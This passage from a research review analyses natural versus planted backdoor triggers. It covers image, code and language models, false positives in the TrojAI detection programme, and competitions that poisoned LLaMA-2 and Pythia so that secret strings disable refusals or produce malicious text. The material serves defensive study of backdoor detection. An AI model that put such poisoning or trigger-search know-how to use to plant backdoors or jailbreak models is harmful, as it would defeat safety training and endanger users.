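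Their remedy is to find such neurons during training, remove the training examples that activate them unusually, and reset the neurons. On average, this made the ASR of standard planted triggers about 55 times lower than in undefended models, but the ASR of natural triggers only 1.75 times lower. At those ratios, an ASR of 90% would fall to less than 2% for a planted trigger and to about 51% for a natural one.

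This difference suggests that the explanation fits planted triggers much better than natural ones. The hyperplane follows from the definition of a fixed patch, so it describes any such trigger but doesn't explain why the model responds to it. Wang and colleagues' main illustration of the neurons comes from a model with a planted backdoor, which the training method confined to known neurons. Natural triggers may be spread over neurons that the model also uses for ordinary pictures, which would be harder to reset.

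### Names and labels in code

Researchers can look for a trigger's source more directly in code, because they can count how often each part of a variable name appears with each label. Chen and colleagues did this for code search and summarisation. For each token, meaning a word or part of a name, they calculated x, the share of its occurrences that go with the target word. For the token "filename" and the target "file", x is the share of occurrences of "filename" that are in code whose description contains "file".

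They then compared each token's share with those of all the other tokens, using the score

z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ is the average share and σ is the standard deviation. If the average share were 2% and the standard deviation 3 percentage points, a token with a share of 21.5% would score 6.5. Chen and colleagues call a token biased if it scores above 3. All six of the CodeBERT triggers they list for these two tasks contain at least one biased token. The trigger for "file" is "align_FN_loads_sam_filename", in which "filename" scores 6.5.

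But the biased tokens are hardly surprising. The trigger that makes the model write "read" is "portion_Answer_Read_Read_READ", and the one for "write" is "rite_Length_Write_Write_Write". The trigger for "data" includes the word "data", which scores 17.8. Code that uses the name "read" often does read something, so the correlation is mostly real information about what code does. The model's mistake is giving a name too much weight when the rest of the code contradicts it. Chen and colleagues call this "dataset bias", which suggests that a better-balanced dataset would remove the correlation, but programmers would still name variables after what the variables do.

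The score also doesn't account for how common a token is. A token that appears only once, in code whose description contains the target word, has a share of 100%. This might help explain why the highest-scoring tokens made poor triggers. A trigger that Chen and colleagues made from the top five did much worse than the triggers found by searching and only slightly better than five random tokens.

Chen and colleagues got better evidence from a further experiment, in which they removed one token at a time from each trigger and measured the effect. Removing the biased token weakened the trigger much more than removing an unbiased one, which usually changed little. For example, the full trigger for "file" moved code to an average position 31% of the way down CodeBERT's search results, but without "filename" the average was 41%. With no working trigger it is about 49%, so "filename" accounts for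 roughly half of the trigger's effect.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a causal intervention. It shows which part of the name misleads the model, but not that the correlation in this dataset made the model sensitive to "filename", because CodeBERT had already learned from other code before fine-tuning. To show that, they would have to remove the correlation from the data, fine-tune CodeBERT again, and see whether the trigger stopped working.

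### Sharing data, architecture or knowledge

Chen and colleagues also tested models with the same architecture but different data, which the CIFAR-10 tests had not done. They fine-tuned one copy each of CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder on Python and another on Java. Triggers found on the Python version still worked on the Java version, but generally less well. In a separate test, they fine-tuned all three architectures on the same Python data, used two of them to find a trigger and tried it on the third. These triggers also lost some of their effect, but they transferred better than the triggers tested across models that shared only an architecture.

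This supports the view that data matter more than architecture, though the comparison was uneven. Only the tests with shared data involved searching on two models at once, which favours triggers that transfer. The Python and Java versions of a model also started from the same pre-trained weights, in addition to sharing an architecture, so some of the transfer between them may come from data that the model saw before fine-tuning.

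The experiment with GPT-3.5 tested a third kind of connection, distillation, in which a smaller model learned to imitate GPT-3.5. Only one trigger carried over, which Chen and colleagues attribute to shared knowledge. But the smaller model had also been pre-trained on 52 million Java methods, and GPT-3.5 may have seen some of the same public code. Training a copy of the smaller model from the same starting point on another model's summaries would help to separate the two explanations.

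To test the effect of the training procedure, Chen and colleagues varied seven settings: the six that Tao and colleagues varied, plus the length at which the model cuts off its input. The trigger's ASR on CodeBERT stayed at around 40%. They conclude that the learning procedure has minimal impact, but each version started from the same pre-trained model, so the test covers only fine-tuning.

It also covers only defect detection, whereas the analysis of biased tokens covers search and summarisation. Because the two results concern different triggers, they cannot show that data matter more than training for any one of them. The evidence for a cause in the data is weakest for defect detection, where natural triggers had the highest ASRs and where the example "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice" looked least like something learned from the dataset.

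### Objects that appear together in photographs

If shortcuts come from things that appear together in the data, searching datasets for such things might reveal possible triggers before anyone trains a model. *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) describes a search of this kind, developed to help study planted backdoors whose triggers are physical objects. Taking thousands of photographs for each experiment is slow, so the method finds suitable ones in existing collections.

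The method represents a dataset as a graph. Each kind of object is a point, and a line joins two objects if they appear in the same pictures, weighted by the number of such pictures. A good trigger object has strong connections to many others. From those others, the method selects a group that seldom appear together, so that the model doesn't learn to associate the wrong object with the target label. In Open Images, a large collection with several labels per picture, one such trigger was jeans, which appear with guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas, scarves, skateboards and horses, among other things. In ImageNet, a chain-link fence appears with tigers, cougars and Arctic foxes.

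Wenger and colleagues created a backdoor by mislabelling pictures that contained the trigger object. If the trigger was jeans, they might label a picture of a guitar and jeans "horse", but leave the correct label on a picture of a guitar without jeans. The mislabelled pictures made up 20% of the training data. The table shows the average results for three trigger objects from Open Images.

| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary pictures (%) | Pictures with the trigger object given the target label (%) |
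|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 79 | 0 |
| Relabelled pictures included | 72 | 68 |

The triggers that Wenger and colleagues call natural are planted triggers in the usual sense. The photographs are natural, but the false labels are data poisoning. Without the relabelling, the trigger objects never made a model predict the target label, so the experiment does not show that ordinary datasets contain working triggers of this kind.

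It does show that an object's connection with a label matters, not just its presence in many pictures. Jeans appear with guitars, scarves and horses, so when the labels are correct, jeans are a weak clue to a picture's class. A natural trigger has to appear often with one class and seldom with any other, like unusual glasses that only one person in a face dataset wears. Wenger and colleagues suggest using their graph to find spurious correlations, but that would mean looking for objects with one strong connection instead of many.

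### A causal score for incidental attributes

The TrojAI testers, whose work Reese and colleagues report, started with a trained model and measured how much its error rate changed when one incidental attribute of the input changed and the true class stayed the same. The attribute could be the time of day a satellite photo was taken, which should not affect whether the photo shows a school or a military base. If the error rate changed a lot, the testers counted the attribute as a natural vulnerability.

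A z-score indicates whether the change is larger than chance would explain. Suppose a model gets 50% of 200 pictures wrong when the attribute is present and 30% of another 200 wrong when it is absent. The overall error rate is 40%, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.049

and z is 0.20 / 0.049, or about 4.1. If the attribute had no effect, a difference this large would be very unlikely.

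In satellite images, the testers found a z-score of −14.3 when they compared error rates on military facilities by hour of day. The minus sign only shows which group had the higher error rate. It is easy to read too much into a score this large.

The testers picked the highest score from many time windows, which tends to exaggerate the effect of the chosen window. Even if the hour had no effect, 24 independent comparisons would have about a 67% chance of producing at least one score beyond 2 in either direction. Selection alone cannot plausibly explain a score of −14.3, but testing that window again on new pictures would give a fairer estimate of its effect.

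The z-score also grows with the number of pictures, so it does not measure how harmful an attribute is. With an overall error rate of 40%, a difference of 20 percentage points would give a z-score of 14.3 with about 2,450 pictures in each group, and a difference of 7 points would give the same score with about 20,000 in each. Someone deciding whether to use the model needs to know the difference itself. The standard error is also too small if many pictures show the same facilities, because repeated pictures of one base are not independent evidence.

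The most serious problem for a causal claim is that it assumes the attributes are independent. The hour affects shadows and brightness, but pictures taken at different hours may also come from different regions, seasons or satellites. If the bases photographed in the morning happen to be in deserts, sand may be causing the model's errors instead of morning light. Comparing pictures of the same bases at different hours, taken by the same satellite in the same season, would rule out much of this confounding.

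## False positives in the IARPA TrojAI programme

The testers who devised the causal score studied clean models because detectors in the TrojAI programme kept classifying some of them as backdoored. The testers wanted to know whether natural triggers were the cause. The programme is well suited to this question because its organisers trained thousands of models themselves and knew which ones they had poisoned. Even so, the published findings appear to conflict.

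### How the programme tested detectors

TrojAI began in 2020. IARPA contracted several research teams to build detectors, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners built the models and ran the tests. They assumed that a customer receives a finished model from an outside supplier and must decide whether to trust it. Reese and colleagues report that the testers trained 19,264 models and planted triggers in about half of them.

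In each round, NIST published labelled models for the teams to practise on and kept other models hidden. Teams uploaded their detectors, and NIST ran them on the hidden models, using machines with no internet access. A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours and see its score on a public leaderboard.

For each model, a detector returns a probability p that the model is backdoored. The main score was initially the cross-entropy averaged over all models, which is −ln(1 − p) for a clean model and −ln(p) for a backdoored one. A detector that always returns 0.5 scores 0.69. For a clean model, the penalty is 2.3 at p = 0.9 and 6.9 at p = 0.999, so teams had a strong reason to avoid confident false positives.

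Some teams improved their cross-entropy without getting better at telling the models apart. In Round 12, one team restricted its detector to two outputs, 0 and 0.92, and achieved the lowest cross-entropy of the round, 0.147. Another of its submissions used a wider range of outputs and had a worse cross-entropy, 0.244, but a higher area under the ROC curve (AUC), 0.992 compared with 0.958. The programme later made AUC its main measure.

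The early image rounds used synthetic traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. NIST's *image classification aug2020* (2020), which describes Round 2, lists two kinds of planted trigger. One was a polygon with 3 to 12 sides placed on the sign, and the other was an Instagram filter, which changed the colours of the whole picture. A trigger could affect one class, two classes or all of them. Half of the 1,104 models in the public set and half of the 144 in the hidden test set were clean.

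False positives were a major issue throughout the programme, according to Reese and colleagues. The testers tried to reduce them by making the models as accurate as they could and by training them to resist adversarial examples, so that planted triggers would stand out. They added this adversarial training in Round 3, which NIST's *image classification dec2020* (2020) describes as otherwise identical in design to Round 2.

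### Natural triggers in the Round 2 models

Liu and colleagues, who competed in the programme, studied the 552 clean models in the public Round 2 set. They report that up to 40% of these models had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

One experiment measured how steeply false positives rise with a detector's size limit by running ABS with limits from 400 pixels (a 20 by 20 square) to 3,200 pixels (about 57 by 57). At 3,200 pixels, ABS reported more than 400 of the 552 clean models (over 72%) as backdoored.

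A limit of 3,200 pixels matches the largest planted polygon in that round. A team that wanted to allow for every planted polygon at full size would therefore have raised false alarms on most of the clean models. A lower limit may be enough in practice, however, since reconstructed triggers are often smaller than the planted ones.

Such high rates are less surprising given how many class pairs a detector has to search. The largest Round 2 models have 25 classes, which makes 600 pairs. If only one pair in 500 had a small natural trigger, and the pairs were independent, a search of every pair would find at least one trigger in about 70% of clean models of that size.

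Liu and colleagues reported that most teams on the Round 2 leaderboard then had AUCs below 0.80, and they blamed false positives. The leaderboard alone does not establish this, because missing backdoored models can also lower AUC. Their results with a filter are better evidence. The filter compares each trigger with the ordinary differences between the two classes. Adding it to ABS removed most of the false positives, and the combination reached an AUC of about 0.90 in the competition.

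### Clean models that several teams misjudged

For each of the first 12 rounds, testers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory took every team's best submission, the one with the lowest cross-entropy on the hidden test models. They then looked for clean models that at least half of these detectors had wrongly given a probability above 0.5 of containing a backdoor. They called each such model a "natural vulnerability candidate", because a weakness in the model itself might explain why several different detectors had failed on it.

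| Round | Type of model | Clean models | Misjudged by at least half of the teams | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image classification | 50 | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | Image classification | 72 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Image classification | 144 | 11 | 8 |
| 4 | Image classification | 144 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | Language | 252 | 36 | 14 |
| 6 | Language | 240 | 16 | 7 |
| 7 | Language | 192 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | Language | 180 | 7 | 4 |
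| 9 | Language | 216 | 22 | 10 |
| 10 | Object detection | 72 | 8 | 11 |
| 11 | Image classification | 108 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | PDF malware detection | 60 | 2 | 3 |

Across all 12 rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%, were misjudged by at least half of the teams. In nine of the rounds, the share was between 4% and 14%. Round 2 is surprising because only two of its 72 hidden clean models were misjudged by at least half of the teams, even though Liu and colleagues had found natural backdoors in up to 40% of the public ones.

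The count can miss many false positives. If four teams each wrongly flag ten of the 72 clean models, with no overlap, then 40 models have caused a false alarm. None of them counts as a candidate, because the other three teams classified each one correctly.

It can also produce candidates that have nothing special about them. If each of four detectors wrongly flags 10% of clean models, and their errors are independent, about 5% of clean models will get two or more flags by chance. That is within the range in the table. The testers could have checked for this by comparing the number of shared errors with the number expected from each team's error rate.

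The count also depends on the quality and number of the detectors. To qualify, a submission needed a cross-entropy of at most 0.65, only slightly better than the 0.69 from always answering 0.5. Few teams may have qualified. A separate analysis of combined detectors, also reported by Reese and colleagues, found eligible detectors from three teams in Round 3 and two in Round 6. If the count for Round 6 also relied on only two teams, a single wrong answer was enough to make a model a candidate.

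### What the misjudged models had in common

The testers next used records of each model's settings, such as its architecture, number of classes and training data, to check whether the candidates had been trained differently from other clean models. But a round had at most 36 candidates, and a group that small will differ from the rest in some ways by chance.

They used a permutation test to allow for this. For each setting, it proceeds as follows:

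1. Draw 10,000 random groups of models, each the same size as the group of candidates.
2. Measure how far the candidates' values are from those of each random group, and average the results.
3. Do the same for every random group, comparing it with all the others.
4. Call the setting significant if the candidates' average distance is larger than that of 95% of the random groups.

For numerical settings, the testers used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If five of six candidates had a value above some level, compared with two of six models in a random group, the distance would be at least 5/6 − 2/6, or 0.5. For categorical settings, such as the choice of dataset, they used the largest difference in any one category's share. They left out Rounds 2, 11 and 12, which had too few candidates.

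In Round 4, the only setting that passed the test was epsilon, which controls how large an adversarial change the training procedure may make to an example. The candidates most often had the largest epsilon available, but many other models with a large epsilon were not candidates. In Round 5, the significant settings included epsilon, the method of adversarial training and the source of the training data. Half of the 36 candidates were trained on the same dataset of Amazon reviews of groceries and gourmet food, one of 11 datasets used. Candidates in Rounds 6 and 9 also tended to share a dataset.

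None of this shows that adversarial training or a particular dataset causes natural triggers. One problem is again the number of comparisons. At the 95% level, testing 20 settings that make no difference would produce one significant result on average, and Round 4 produced one from six candidates. Epsilon appeared again in Round 5, which makes coincidence less likely, but the pattern did not hold in every round.

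The other problem is that the test measures detectors' mistakes, which can have causes other than triggers. Reese and colleagues point out that the grocery reviews might give models natural vulnerabilities, or might differ so much from the other datasets that detectors generalise badly to models trained on the reviews. Adversarial training raises the same difficulty, because the testers found in a separate analysis of Rounds 4 and 6 that it was also associated with how well the best detectors recognised *poisoned* models. If it makes models harder to judge in general, detectors will misjudge more clean models with a large epsilon even if those models contain no unusual triggers.

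There is also some evidence against the idea that adversarial training causes false positives by creating natural triggers. The team behind the ABS filter reports that natural triggers are prevalent when developers do not use adversarial training, as in Round 2. This agrees with Tao and colleagues' finding that retraining a model against patches makes natural patches less effective.

Rounds 2 and 3 can be roughly compared, because adversarial training was the only difference in their design. The share of clean models that were misjudged was 3% without it and 8% with it. With so few candidates, the difference has a z-score of only about 1.4, so it could easily be chance. The teams had also changed their detectors between rounds. A proper test would be to train otherwise identical models with several values of epsilon, search each one for triggers and run the same detectors on all of them.

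### Searching for patches in the Round 11 models

The testers looked for natural triggers directly in the models from the last image-classification round. NIST's *image classification sep2022* (2022) states that each model had 0, 1, 2 or 4 planted triggers. Some polygon triggers worked only on a certain part of the sign. The models had also received adversarial training of varying strength.

The testers wanted to know whether clean models respond to patches resembling the planted polygons. For each model, they picked a victim class at random and optimised a patch to make the model consistently misclassify pictures of that class. They added the patch while creating each picture so that it would look like a planted trigger, but had to leave out effects such as rain and fog, which are difficult to optimise through. They repeated the search five times per model from different random starting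 points.

Background patches sat in the top right corner of the 256 by 256 pixel images and measured 48, 32 or 16 pixels. Foreground patches lay on the traffic sign and covered 50–75%, 35–50% or 5–15% of it. The smallest foreground patches most closely matched the planted polygons.

Large background patches worked very well on both clean and poisoned models, apparently because the model treated the patch as the main sign in the picture. Medium ones worked slightly less well. Small ones typically had a median ASR below 20% over the five attempts, though a few models were still vulnerable. Small patches worked better on the sign than in the background. Overall, clean and poisoned models had similar ASRs, except that some poisoned models had unusually high ASRs for small and medium patches on the sign.

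To check whether the content of the patch mattered, the testers replaced it with plain black, random noise or a traffic sign the model had never learned. In the background, black and noise had no effect at any size, and the unfamiliar sign did much worse than the optimised patch. On the sign itself, all three had some effect, as expected when something covers most of a traffic sign. With small patches, noise and unfamiliar signs nearly always had ASRs below 10%. Black patches sometimes did better, but optimised patches were always the most effective. The models were therefore responding to particular patterns, not merely to the loss of part of the sign.

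The testers then looked at poisoned models where small patches on the sign had ASRs above 80%. For victim classes with a planted trigger, 73% of the patches sent pictures to the same wrong class as that trigger. Most of these patches looked similar to the planted polygon, even though the search had no information about it. For victim classes without a planted trigger, only 18% of the patches sent pictures to the target class of any planted trigger.

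With these patches, the search had rediscovered the planted trigger, which explains why some poisoned models had such high ASRs. The testers therefore removed every patch that shared a victim or target class with a planted trigger, and the remaining ASRs were similar in clean and poisoned models for all sizes and positions. This shows that a poisoned model's other weaknesses are about the same as a clean model's, but not that natural triggers are as strong as planted ones, because the rediscovered triggers had been removed from the comparison.

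### An ambiguous limit of 80%

The testers conclude that natural triggers in these models are weaker than planted ones, which they had designed to work almost every time. Their main evidence is their statement that no small patch on the sign with "the same source or target label as an intentional trigger" had an ASR above 80%. Taken literally, this contradicts the rest of the chapter, because the patches that shared labels with planted triggers were the ones that had recovered those triggers, and the testers say these patches typically had very high ASRs.

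The sentence is probably missing a "not". With it, the sentence would mean that no small patch exceeded 80% unless it shared a label with a planted trigger. Clean models have no planted triggers, so the 80% limit would apply to every small patch on the sign. This reading fits the conclusion much better.

But the figure of 18% is hard to reconcile even with the corrected sentence. If it describes patches with ASRs above 80%, the other 82% exceeded that limit without sharing a victim or target class with any planted trigger. The numbers can be consistent if the testers used 80% to select models and then counted all the patches found on them, including weaker ones. The description allows either reading, so 80% is not a safe threshold for telling natural triggers from planted ones.

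Comparing natural triggers with planted triggers that work every time may also make detection look easier than it is. A detector does not have the planted trigger, so it can measure only the ASR of its own reconstruction. Reese and colleagues describe this problem for ODSCAN, a detector for models that locate objects in pictures. Patches on clean models can have ASRs above 50%, while reconstructions of planted triggers often reach only 50% to 70%. A natural trigger with an ASR of 70% would be weaker than a planted trigger that works every time, but at least as strong as many reconstructions. ODSCAN therefore also considers how confident the model is in each object it reports.

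### Why the findings seem to conflict

Reese and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations and natural vulnerabilities in clean models often led to false positives. According to the Round 11 experiment, natural vulnerabilities do not appear to have interfered with the programme's metrics. The chapter on test methods gives a third account, in which the false positives were often ordinary misclassification errors.

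The first two statements can be reconciled, because natural triggers could have caused many false positives without making the metrics invalid. In Round 11, the testers asked whether "clean" and "poisoned" were still the right labels for scoring detectors. If natural triggers had been just like planted ones, it would have been unfair to mark a detector wrong for reporting them. The testers decided that the labels were sound, so a detector that flags a clean model has made a real mistake and should score lower.

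The experiment provides little evidence about how often natural triggers caused false positives. It measured how well patches worked, but not whether detectors flagged the models on which they worked best. The testers had hoped to look for a correlation between the two, but only one of the 108 clean models in Round 11 was misjudged by at least half of the teams, which left almost nothing to correlate. By this count, false positives were less common in Round 11 than in any other round.

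The two figures for Round 2 plausibly differ because the two studies counted different things. Liu and colleagues counted models with natural backdoors, and the false alarms of one scanner without its filter. The testers counted errors shared by at least half of the teams' best detectors. Chance cannot account for the gap, because if half of the teams had misjudged 40% of the hidden clean models, there would have been about 29 candidates instead of two.

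The teams that built those best detectors also had considerable help. Reese and colleagues say that teams had to design filters to remove false positives, and in Round 2 they could tune these filters on 552 labelled clean models resembling the hidden ones. A team could learn from those models how small a natural trigger tends to be and set its threshold accordingly. This tuning did not carry over well to other models. When the testers ran Round 2 detectors on later rounds, even the better ones generalised only a little to Round 3, and one of the two leading teams' detectors did poorly on Round 4. A company with one downloaded model and no collection of similar ones should therefore not expect a false-positive rate as low as 3%.

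Trigger size explains more of the disagreement. The conclusion about Round 11 rests on small patches that covered 5–15% of the sign, whereas ABS raised most of its false alarms when it could use up to 3,200 pixels. A background patch of 48 by 48 pixels covers 2,304, and patches of that size also worked consistently on clean models in Round 11. In both studies, then, large patches fooled clean models easily. It is still unclear how many clean models have a strong trigger as small as the typical planted one, and adversarial training may have made such triggers rarer in Round 11 than in Round 2. One way to test this would be to run the Round 11 patch search on the clean models from Round 2 and compare the results with the models that ABS flagged.

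## Trigger searches in language models whose planted triggers are known

The Round 11 testers could tell which patches had rediscovered a planted trigger because they had planted the triggers themselves. Other researchers have done the same with large language models. They plant a trigger, search the model as a defender would, and compare the results with what they planted. Any other string that works as a trigger is unintended.

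An unintended trigger found in these models may not be natural, because researchers poisoned the models. It may be a variant of the planted trigger, a side effect of the poisoning, or a weakness the model would have had anyway. Telling these apart requires a clean model trained the same way, which only some of the studies include.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023

This competition, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, used the openly available Pythia language models. The organisers fine-tuned each model to produce 100 malicious target texts, each in response to any of ten triggers, so each model had 1,000 planted triggers. Participants received the weights, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the smaller of two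 models, with 1.4 billion parameters.

The organisers scored each entry in two ways, both using BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many words and short word sequences two texts share. One score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), measures whether the submitted strings work. It is the average BLEU between the text that the model generates and the target. The other score, called recall, measures whether the strings match the planted ones. For target i it is

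Recall_i = (1/|Y_i|) Σ max BLEU(x, y)

where the sum runs over the planted triggers y in the set Y_i, and the maximum is over the submitted strings x. If a target had two planted triggers whose closest matches scored 0.30 and 0.04, its recall would be 0.17.

| Search method | Does the string work? (REASR) | Does it match? (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| UAT | 0.030 | 0.131 |
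| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

UAT is the word-swapping search of Wallace and colleagues. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is a closely related method that uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tests a random sample of them and keeps the best. The winning team's version almost always produced the target text, and most other participants also scored close to 1 on this measure.

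The winners' recall, about 0.17, was close to chance. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences resembling the example triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17 through accidental overlaps, so the winners may not have beaten chance at all. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gives the chance level as 0.14, which the winners beat by 0.027. The UAT strings hardly ever worked but still had a recall of 0.131, so most of the score seems to come from common words. Maloyan also warns against reading the score as ordinary recall, since 0.17 does not mean that the team recovered 17% of the triggers.

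Participants failed to match the planted triggers even though they had the exact target texts and 200 example triggers, which a real defender would seldom have. One reason is that many planted triggers were not local optima. Maloyan and colleagues found that an optimiser starting from a planted trigger could easily find a string that worked better. A search for the most effective string can therefore move past the planted trigger. The organisers tried to correct this in the models for the final phase, but only partly succeeded.

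The planting may still be partly responsible for these unintended strings. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives the perspective of a team that won one of the competition's tracks. According to Maloyan and colleagues, this team noticed that a search for one target's trigger went much faster when it started from a planted trigger for a different target, even when the texts had nothing in common. Planting 1,000 triggers had apparently made the model easier to steer in general. Searching an untouched Pythia model for triggers that produce the same target texts would show the size of this effect.

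Maloyan attributes the gap between the two scores to the enormous number of possible strings, and suspects that the gap widens as models grow. The experiments covered only the model with 1.4 billion parameters, so the effect of model size is untested.

### A competition to find planted jailbreaks

Each trigger in the 2023 challenge was a complete prompt for one particular text, whereas a trigger usually works on many inputs. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition closer to the usual case. It concerned jailbreaks, inputs that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The organisers trained five copies of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on human preferences to give safe answers. They poisoned 25% of each copy's training data so that a different secret string would switch off each copy's refusals.

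Participants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible when added to any question. A separate model scored the answers, with lower scores for more harmful ones. The table compares the average scores with no string, with the planted trigger, and with the best of the 12 valid entries.

| Model | No string | Planted trigger | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 |
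| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 |

On model 4, one participant, Krystof Mitka, recovered the planted trigger exactly. Another team found a string that shares no tokens with that trigger but led to more harmful answers, so anyone who ranked the two strings by their effect would have picked the wrong one as the attacker's. On model 1, seven teams brought the score below −4 with strings that look little like the planted one.

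In the other four models, nobody found a trigger that beat the planted one. Rando and colleagues conclude that planted backdoors are a strong upper bound on bad behaviour. That may depend on how heavily they poisoned the data. Earlier work had found that poisoning 5% of the data was enough for a successful attack, and a backdoor planted with less poisoned data might not stand out as much.

The two best teams relied mainly on comparing the five models' token embeddings. All five models started from the same base model, so a token whose embedding differed sharply between one model and the others had probably appeared unusually often in that model's poisoned data. For four of the models, this reduced a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. The comparison is useful because it gives evidence about how a model was trained, which a string's effect on the model does not. But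 as Rando and colleagues point out, a defender is unlikely to have several versions of a model that differ only in their poison. Mitka also used a published hint that some of the triggers were readable English to guess missing words in the trigger for model 5.

### Many working tokens in one model

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection of roughly 800 backdoored models. They fine-tuned six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways when the trigger is present: comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, write in a very negative tone, or disparage one famous person. For each configuration, they also trained a clean control without the poisoned examples. They assumed that a defender has the weights and knows which misbehaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of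 the model.

The simplest search did best. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tried each candidate on about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate (ASR). The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17. A defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't add it to the list. For a one-token trigger, they could get the same result by testing the whole vocabulary, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 three-token phrases, which is too many to test.

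Many tokens that nobody had planted also triggered the behaviour. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model backdoored to stop refusing requests, their median ASR was 53%. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model backdoored to label harmful requests as safe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the planted trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In two other configurations, the planted trigger ranked 23rd and 345th. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a high ASR is evidence that somebody can elicit the behaviour, but not proof of a planted trigger.

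Most of these extra triggers are probably side effects of the poisoning. The researchers report that their backdoored models are significantly more susceptible to ordinary jailbreaks, and they suggest treating such broad weakness as a warning sign even if the exact trigger isn't found. This sign is ambiguous because they built the clean controls for the refusal backdoors using harmful requests paired with refusals, which gave those models extra training in refusing. A model innocently fine-tuned on other data, without such examples, might also be easier to jailbreak than the controls.

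Hughes and colleagues also used GCG to search for a five-token string that would make the model start its answer by complying. The search found generic jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A workshop abstract on the benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, describes this as the likely outcome of searching for backdoors in poisoned models.

### Using curvature to pick out the planted trigger

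In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compare GCG, a gradient search, with a scan based on curvature (second derivatives). GCG recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time, as did a variant that also rewarded changes in the model's internal signal for refusal. The curvature-based scan recovered it 42% of the time.

The scan starts with a number B, which measures how strongly the model's internal state points towards refusal. It then calculates how a small change in the input x would alter the sensitivity of B to the weights θ:

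M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

M is a large table of numbers, and σ₁ denotes the biggest effect that an input change of a fixed size can have according to this table. The score for a candidate string c is

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt alone)

If σ₁ is 10 for a harmful prompt and 6 once c is added, ρ is 0.6. Hughes and colleagues reasoned that a planted trigger makes the computation bypass the weights that produce refusals, which should make ρ small. An ordinary jailbreak makes the model less likely to refuse, but refusal still depends on those weights.

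*ToxScreen* kept only candidates with an ASR of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80, which removed most of the unintended triggers and kept nearly all the planted ones. This is one of the more promising results in the field, but the paper gives the ρ limit as 0.70 where it defines the test and 0.80 where it reports this result. *ToxScreen* also applied the filter to backdoored models, so it did not measure how many natural triggers in a clean model would pass.

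The comparison between 42% and 0% overstates the advantage of curvature, because the scan ranks single tokens while GCG must build a five-token string. That string might contain a one-token trigger but cannot match it exactly.

A low ρ also does not identify the attacker's exact string. In one Llama model, the researchers planted phrases referring to a US president. The names of two other presidents, which they had not planted, had ASRs of up to 97%, with ρ between 0.14 and 0.22. The model had evidently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general. The names worked because of the poisoning, so the test correctly linked them to a backdoor.

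### The "Respond Spanish:" argument

If a user puts "Respond Spanish:" in front of a text, a language model will answer in Spanish. The phrase is short and fixed, and it reliably changes the model's behaviour on almost any input. Hughes and colleagues say it is mechanically a sort of backdoor, though nobody minds because it isn't malicious. They think models contain a nearly infinite number of such phrases, so a search for anything that changes a model's behaviour would produce a great many false positives. They add that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, and conclude that a defender cannot find one without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do.

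*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* provides some experimental support for the comparison. It examines models with 1 to 24 billion parameters in which a trigger planted during pretraining switches the output language. The study identifies which attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another, process the trigger and which normally encode the output language. The overlap, measured as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was between 0.18 and 0.43. Two lists of ten heads with four in common would have an overlap of 4/16, or 0.25. A planted language trigger therefore works partly through the same components as an ordinary request for Spanish.

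Tao and colleagues' four-property definition still excludes the Spanish phrase. It requires that people judge the input the same way with and without the trigger, and anyone who reads "Respond Spanish:" understands that the request has changed. But a search algorithm cannot apply this condition by itself, because somebody has to specify which changes in behaviour would be wrong, and that is much the same as specifying the attack objective.

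Knowing the objective doesn't reveal which trigger the attacker planted, either. Participants in the 2023 challenge knew the exact text of the objective, but their strings matched the planted triggers barely better than chance.

### Microsoft's scanner for memorised poison

Researchers at Microsoft tried to manage without the objective. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that uses two tendencies of backdoored language models. Such models often memorise their poisoned training examples, and they process trigger tokens in an unusual way. The scanner has four steps:

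1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce training examples, and do so more precisely for poisoned examples than for clean ones.
2. Collect the character sequences that recur in this text.
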